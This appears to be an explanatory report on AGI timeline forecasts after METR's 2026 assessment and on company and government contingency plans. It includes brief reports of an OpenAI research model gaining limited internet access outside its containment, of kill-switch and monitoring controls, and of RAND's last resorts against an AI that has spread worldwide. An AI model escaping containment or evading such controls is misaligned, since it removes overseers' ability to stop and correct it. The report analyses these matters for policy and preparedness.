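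Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their dates much earlier. All of them now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, had given SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

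The group took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times (80% of a doubling, taken proportionally, is 2^0.8, or about 1.7). Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. When the group kept only the simulated futures with that speed-up, the median date for SAR was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 moved the median later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

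Keeping only the matching futures is a reasonable way to update a model if the new measurement is right. But a result that was very unlikely under the model may also mean that the measurement is too high. If the true overall speed-up is 1.4 times, METR's figure for all developers, and AI causes 80% of it, then AI's contribution is 1.3 times. That is at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected, and would justify a much smaller change in the dates.

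### Bottlenecks in coding, compute and judgement

AI might speed up part of a researcher's job far more than the whole job. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each contributor was producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used the figure to estimate how much faster researchers had become. He assumed that they had spent half their time coding and half on other work, such as thinking and planning, and that AI helped only with the coding. In the standard economic model he used, output is then proportional to the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times the output. If AI uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same job, the estimate falls to 2.1, and it would fall further if much of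 the new code were barely useful. Kwa's own central estimate was about 2.5.

In his model, extra code can partly substitute for missing thought. Without that substitution, even instant coding would at most double a researcher's output. Kwa's estimate is for the spring, so it doesn't directly contradict Cotra's tenfold figure for November. For both to be right, though, the speed-up would have had to quadruple in about half a year.

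Experiments are a second bottleneck. The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but later argued against a 2027 date in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). He noted that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, but not growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he estimated that accounting for growth in experiment compute would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

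He used a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If experiment compute stays on trend, researchers must work 5.3 times as fast to make software improve 2.5 times as fast. If experiment compute also rises to 2.5 times its trend, they need to work only 2.5 times as fast. This matters for the forecast because a company can run more copies of a program more easily than it can multiply its chips.

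Tadepalli also tested whether very large speed-ups are believable. By the same formula, a company whose researchers were seven times faster with AI would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than lose the AI. (7^(0.55/0.45) = 10.8, and one part in 10.8 is about 9%.) He doubted that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that trade. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep OpenAI's newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. That implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times.

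The comparison is unfair to Anthropic's staff in one respect, because OpenAI's question measured the gain over GPT-5.2, which was less than a year old and already useful, rather than over working without AI. The figure for all AI help must therefore be higher than 1.3. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 12 shows how much the answer depends on the question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up strictly: the company would do equally well without AI if every technical employee worked four hours for each hour that passed. Someone who finished one report five times faster might answer "5x" without meaning a speed-up in this sense.

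The third bottleneck is judgement. The poor results on METR's test-design task suggest that models are still weak at deciding which research is worth doing. Better judgement would save experiments as well as time, so this weakness worsens the shortage of compute. The weakness may not last. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Lifland and colleagues extended Anthropic's automation figures and forecast SAR in late 2027. However, Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models, and leading a project is easier than choosing a good one.

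Even full automation of AI research might not lead quickly to human-level AI. Tadepalli notes that people who expect human-level AI to arrive late often accept that AI research could be automated soon. But they think AI would still need data from medicine, law or management that nobody can produce inside an AI company. METR's assessment contains no evidence about whether automated research would lead quickly to human-level AI.

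### Why one forecast says 2027 and another 2050

The two dates are partly for different things. SAR concerns one profession, whose work is done on computers and often has results that a program can score. HLMI also includes physical work, so someone could expect SAR in 2027 and still accept the survey date of 2047 for HLMI.

That explanation does not work for TED-AI, because LEAP's definition of AGI also leaves out physical work. LEAP's standard is also easier in most respects, since the AI doesn't have to beat the top experts. Yet the AI Futures group gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some of the gap comes from LEAP's requirements that the system be on sale and that most of the panel accept it as AGI. The AI Futures forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and LEAP's does not. These differences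 might account for several years of the gap, but hardly for two decades.

The panellists also answered by 11 May 2026, before METR's assessment. New evidence changed minds quickly that autumn. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Dwarkesh Patel among those revising their forecasts. In 2023 he gave AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2040, and he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics. The survey's date can't fully explain the gap, because in August the AI Futures group already expected much faster progress than the panel did.

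The largest disagreement is about how much automated AI research will speed up further AI progress. In the AI Futures Model, automated research leads rapidly to AI that can do other kinds of work, so a measured speed-up at one company makes every later milestone arrive sooner. Someone who expects chips, experiments or missing data to slow progress can accept the same measurement and hardly change their forecast for AGI.

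The panel already looks too cautious about the measured trend. On the simple curve, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of nearly seven hours, so models will probably reach eight hours at 80% well before 2030, the median expert's date. The group's 2027 forecast calls for caution because its date for automated coding moved about three years later and then most of the way back within a year. The group will have been wrong about SAR if AI companies still depend on their human researchers at the end of 2027 and no one has deliberately slowed development.

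## 2023 to 2026: what governments and companies have planned

Some AI companies and the US government have begun to plan for an early arrival of human-level AI. Since 2023 several companies have published thresholds for dangerous abilities, and in October 2026 the US government created a task force to plan for threats from advanced AI. But a contingency plan needs a trigger, a decision-maker and an action, and most of these arrangements lack at least one.

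Anthropic has the most precise trigger, and evidence from November 2026 suggests the company may already have reached it. But Anthropic itself decides whether it has reached the trigger, and it has promised mostly more security, monitoring and reporting in response.

### Who could declare that human-level AI has arrived

No government is known to have made anyone responsible for declaring that human-level AI exists. The closest thing to a formal procedure came from a business agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025. Under the agreement, if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Before that, the decision was up to OpenAI's board.

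As announced, the agreement had all three parts of a plan. OpenAI's declaration was the trigger, the panel made the decision, and the action, which concerned only money and property, was to end OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. A neutral panel made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, but the announcement did not name the panel's members or the standard they would apply. The panel also had nothing to verify unless OpenAI made a declaration, so it could not have warned anyone about a system that OpenAI chose not to disclose.

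On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Researchers had used the term for machines far beyond human ability. If it now covers every chatbot, officials need another name for the event a contingency plan would address.

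A US executive order on AI and security, published in the Federal Register (2026) in June, gives the National Security Agency (NSA) a procedure for recognising the most advanced models. The procedure does not compare models with people. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which new models count as "frontier" models. Developers in the scheme can ask in advance whether a model they are working on is likely to qualify.

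The NSA could use a similar test to recognise human-level AI. Keeping the threshold secret prevents companies from tuning their models to stay just below it. But the NSA will inform developers and researchers of its verdicts only "as appropriate", so the public might never learn that a model had crossed the threshold.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic has published its trigger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for AI that automates research. The company considers it met in either of two cases:

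- **Replacement.** Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- **Dramatic acceleration.** AI is progressing, or Anthropic expects it to progress, twice as fast as it otherwise would. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, so that progress seems likely to speed up further.

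The replacement case resembles the AI Futures group's Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. Neither case requires human-level AI, and nor does that milestone. This makes the threshold more useful as a warning, because AI could reach it before reaching human level.

The baseline for the acceleration case is the fastest pace that AI progress kept up for at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In Anthropic's example, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Twice the normal pace fits two such years into one, for 81-fold growth (9 × 9). On the same scale, 1.9 times the normal pace means 65-fold growth (9^1.9), and 1.4 times means about 22-fold.

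The February 2026 version stated this threshold less clearly, as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth of AI's abilities or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic (2026) specified that the threshold refers to the growth of abilities.

That is a much harder standard, because more productive researchers still have to wait for experiments. Kwa estimated that Anthropic's researchers were about 2.5 times as productive that spring, which would have met the threshold on the easier reading. Anthropic described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy. Even if Anthropic had always meant the stricter standard, a trigger that careful readers can interpret in two very different ways is likely to cause an argument when someone has to apply it.

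In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its earlier research threshold, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Whether Anthropic has already crossed it

In early November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the dramatic-acceleration threshold. The same week, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Cotra compared that report with the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

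Her reading is reasonable because the policy does not require much certainty. Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling, and AI's role in it only has to be plausible. Someone who agrees with Tadepalli that AI causes less than half of the acceleration could still call its share substantial.

Whether the pace has doubled is more open to dispute. Progress was 1.9 times the earlier pace on METR's main index, just short of double, and 1.4 times in a comparison that included other developers' models. But METR's earlier period ran until October 2025, when AI was already helping programmers, and the policy's baseline is supposed to exclude significant help from AI. If AI had already raised the earlier pace, recent progress would be a higher multiple of the policy's baseline than METR's figures suggest.

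The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but it is strong enough that the company should have to explain why it thinks it hasn't. This was the most carefully worded trigger in the industry, yet within months of its final revision, the company and an informed outsider gave different accounts of whether it had been met. Yudkowsky predicted in his fire-alarm argument that people would dispute every sign of approaching AGI. A precise definition has improved matters by narrowing the dispute to a few measurable questions, but someone still has to decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

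### What Anthropic has promised to do

The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans for this threshold include:

- **Security research.** Anthropic will fund ambitious projects to find much stronger defences against the best-resourced attackers.
- **Internal monitoring.** It will keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for misconduct by staff or by AI systems.
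- **Testing.** It will examine its models' behaviour systematically, and will train its own testers until they find more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.
- **Publication.** It will publish Risk Reports on the results, with review by at least one outside expert.

The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody, from attackers backed by the most capable states to its own staff and chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic writes that it cannot unilaterally commit to following these recommendations. It could therefore cross the threshold, fall short of what it believes safety requires, and continue without breaking its policy.

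Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were stricter. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a rule under which the company would stop training a model at a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped this rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

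Anthropic says it made the change because a lone pause could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would fall too far behind to do useful safety research. This is a real problem, and a company that ignored it might give up its influence for nothing. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will stop at any threshold.

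Anthropic still promises to delay development and release, but only if two conditions are met. It must have, or be about to have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and it must have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic comes to believe its lead is no longer significant. OpenAI's best models are close to Anthropic's on many public tests, so the second condition will probably not be met. Anthropic also says it remains free to pause in any other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

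Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board's members. The two officers also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Revisions can fix mistakes like the ambiguous threshold, but they could also loosen a rule shortly before it would apply.

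A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. Anthropic handles these duties in documents separate from its scaling policy, so the promises in that policy are apparently still voluntary.

### What outsiders can check

Because of the redactions in METR's assessment, outsiders can't judge for themselves whether Anthropic has met its threshold. The policy allows Anthropic to withhold material from its Risk Reports to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, or to comply with the law. Anthropic must acknowledge each redaction and aims to give a brief reason for it.

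To make up for this, Anthropic must arrange an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model above the research threshold and the redactions would leave readers unable to judge the report's conclusions. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report and could object if the public version were misleading.

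Outside review can produce real criticism, as it did for an earlier report. Anthropic let METR read five passages of its February 2026 Risk Report that it had removed from the public version. METR published its conclusion that the section on automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because Anthropic's argument did not account for the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before automating it fully. Anthropic then supplied more private evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, including results from its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

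But a reviewer has no power to stop anything. Anthropic wants the reviews to carry "significant weight" with the public and its staff, while its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions.

The reviews may also come late. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving one. If it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days, but only the full reports require outside review. If AI is progressing twice as fast as before, a six-month gap between reports covers what used to be a year of progress.

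### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI recently paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in response to a warning. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and followed a research model gaining limited access to the internet, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November 2026. OpenAI has since removed live internet access from frontier training, and it continually tests the containment with its strongest models. It also requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release.

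The company also built a central system that can stop the output of a running job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is fast by human standards, but one copy of a model producing 100 tokens a second would write another 3,500 tokens in that time. The 35 seconds start when the order is given, so the total delay also depends on how soon someone notices the problem and has the authority to act.

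The September pause is good evidence that a leading company can stop its most important work for eleven days and then resume it. But OpenAI was responding to a containment failure, which is easy to recognise once someone has found it. Anthropic's threshold concerns a model that can replace the company's researchers. Such a model could work exactly as intended, and then no failure would alert the company.

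### What the US government has set up

The US government's approach relies on the companies' cooperation. In August 2026 officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the meeting led to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. On 29 September, the day of the renaming order, the White House also announced an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

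The White House has not published the framework, so nobody outside the process can tell how good it is. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that even the companies involved were essentially relying on memory. Its sources said that the framework had no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by a model before its release. A breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had exposed this gap. The gap is serious for anyone worried about an early arrival, because the first signs would probably appear in models that only their developers were using.

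In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, which might fill such gaps. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Its three vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the federal personnel office and the Pentagon, and the defence and treasury secretaries are also expected to serve. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that it will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations.

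The force has to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. The report will also cover how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches, and recommendations for a better response will follow. Its charter tells it to "develop plans for responding to SI-enabled threats to our society" while avoiding overregulation. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

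This gives senior officials the job of writing a plan, with a deadline for the first step, which is more than the government had before. But the force does not yet have a trigger or an agreed response. Its recommendations will concern powers that agencies already hold, so they may not help if an emergency requires a new one, such as the power to order a company to stop a training run. "SI-enabled threats" could also mean mainly cyberattacks and weapons, which are urgent but do not include the arrival of AI that can do most people's work.

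### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has the strongest legal power. Under its AI Act, if the European Commission has serious and substantiated concerns that a general-purpose model poses a risk on a very large scale, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The law therefore specifies a trigger, a decision-maker and an action, backed by fines. But it mainly covers models on the European market, and it is less clear what the Commission could do about a model that an American company uses only internally. Because the trigger is a judgement of risk, officials could also disagree for months about whether it has been met.

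RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, thought Europe needed more than this. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025), they asked the EU to commission a report on preparing for AGI. Such a report could assign responsibilities before anyone needs them, but like the one due from the Super Intelligence Force, it would only be the start of a plan.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) covers how to detect such incidents, alert the right authorities and contain them. Another RAND study from 2025 found serious problems with three last resorts against an AI system that had already spread around the world: disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the system down. These problems are a good reason to act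 earlier, while a system is still inside a few known data centres and an order like OpenAI's halt command could stop it.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, so it could be among the first public bodies to recognise a warning sign. But the government did not give it the power to block a release, and it depends on companies' cooperation. In China, President Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI. China controls its companies more closely than Britain does, so it could probably act on a warning faster, but outsiders know little about what Chinese officials would treat as a warning.

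### Proposals to control the pace

Employees of frontier AI companies have asked governments for help with the competitive pressure that led Anthropic to drop its pledge. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It says that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It adds that society might need more time, but that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

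They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not list the tools, though one would presumably let countries check each other's training runs.

One signatory, John Schulman of the company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Yudkowsky had said that a fire alarm creates common knowledge, and a thousand colleagues signing together make it easier for the next person to express concern. The statement's modest wording probably helped attract so many names, but it left out any trigger, so a government that agreed with all of it still wouldn't know when to use the tools.

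Larsen, Dean and colleagues, in *AI 2040*, propose something far more specific. The group includes several authors of *AI 2027*, who think that AI companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, and that the present race could end in extinction or in a few people controlling the world. Their "Plan A" is a story in which governments avoid both:

1. **A deal.** In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence.
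2. **Open research.** Developers make all AI research public, so governments can see what is happening and enforce limits, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.
3. **Deterrence.** Countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which, as the name suggests, each could destroy the others' AI hardware.
4. **Delay.** Companies in several countries improve AI slowly and in step, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

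Larsen and colleagues stress that this is a recommendation, not their best guess about what will happen. They chose to write a story because they think most AI policies fail what they call scenario scrutiny. If it is hard to write a detailed and plausible account of a policy succeeding, the policy is probably weaker than it looks. They compare scenario scrutiny with US military rehearsals for a war over Taiwan.

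*AI 2040* sets its deal in 2029, but Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, who worked on it, also signed the November 2026 forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. If that forecast is right, the deal would come about two years late. The group says it would like to see something like Plan A soon and chose the dates only to make the story concrete. But a treaty between rival powers that includes inspections and open research could hardly be ready within a year.

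Open research could also help countries outside the deal, or secret projects, catch up. The plan depends on governments finding such projects in time, so the group has written supplements on covert projects and verification.

The existing arrangements have gaps. Suppose that in April 2027 a fictional American company, Northgate, finds that its newest model can do all the work of its 800 researchers. The NSA may have classified it as a frontier model, but the framework is voluntary, so the agency can't require Northgate to do anything. The Super Intelligence Force has delivered its report, and the White House is still considering the recommendations. Northgate has no plans to sell the model, so the European Commission has no product to withdraw from its market. Northgate's managers therefore decide what to do next, and they may know that a rival is three months behind.

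A smaller plan could improve this considerably. The law might require Northgate to tell a named agency within a week and give that agency's staff access to the model. It might also forbid Northgate to let the model train a successor until the staff had finished a 30-day inspection. None of this needs a treaty or an agreed definition of AGI.

### The case against planning for superintelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that plans of this kind are based on a mistaken view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. They expect it to change the world profoundly over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, there will be no single moment of arrival for a plan to respond to.

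Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that preparing for superintelligence can do harm. If governments try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, they concentrate power, and a single failure can then affect everyone. The two researchers would rather make society more resilient, meaning better able to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause. That includes stronger defences against cyberattacks and better monitoring of how people use AI and where it fails.

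The small effect of AI on GDP and employment up to 2026 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view well. But slow adoption does little to prevent the automation of AI research, because an AI company can start using its own model as soon as it has trained one. METR measured this kind of use. The research might still run short of chips, experiments or data, and then Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the pace.

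Much of what they recommend would be worthwhile whether or not AI is a normal technology. Requiring companies to report incidents involving unreleased models, for example, would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology and give the government warning if it is not. The dispute is about measures that have large drawbacks from the start, such as holding back superintelligence until 2040. If AI were a normal technology, that delay would deprive the world of years of better medicine and cheaper goods while adding very little safety.

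The US government objects for a different reason. In September 2026 Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown to give developers more time to evaluate new models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. The administration thinks slowing down would help China. Riley reports that Clayton said "the risk of not being first is high" and rejected a slowdown as a strategy for any American.

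The objection is strong against a long slowdown by the United States alone, since Chinese developers would not have to wait. It is much weaker against a pause like OpenAI's, which lasted eleven days, and weaker still against preparing to verify a future agreement that would also bind China. Without that preparation, a president who came to believe that AI was becoming uncontrollable would have to either let development continue or stop it in the United States alone. Being first is also worth less if nobody can control the result, though officials who doubt that danger will reasonably give this point less weight.

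### How the plans compare

| Plan | Trigger | Decision-maker | Action | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI agreement, as announced in October 2025 | OpenAI declares that it has built AGI | Independent expert panel | Revenue sharing and some research rights end | Contract |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | AI could replace its researchers, or progress doubles with automated research as a plausible cause | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Security, monitoring and reports; delay only with a clear lead | Voluntary |
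| OpenAI's halt procedure | An order to halt; in September, a model's access to the internet led to a pause | OpenAI | Stop a job's output within 35 seconds | Voluntary |
| US framework for frontier models | A model passes a secret benchmark | NSA | Government review | Voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | None yet | Clayton's group, reporting to Trump and Wiles | Report by about February 2027, then recommendations | Agencies' existing powers |
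| EU AI Act | Serious concern about a very large-scale risk | European Commission | Require safeguards, restrictions or withdrawal | Binding law |
| RAND Europe and Centre for Future Generations | None | The EU | Commission a report on preparing for AGI | Proposal |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None | US government, with other countries | Develop tools for slowing AI research | Request |
| *AI 2040* | A US–China agreement, dated 2029 in the story | Governments that join | Open all research and delay superintelligence to 2040 | Proposal for an international deal |
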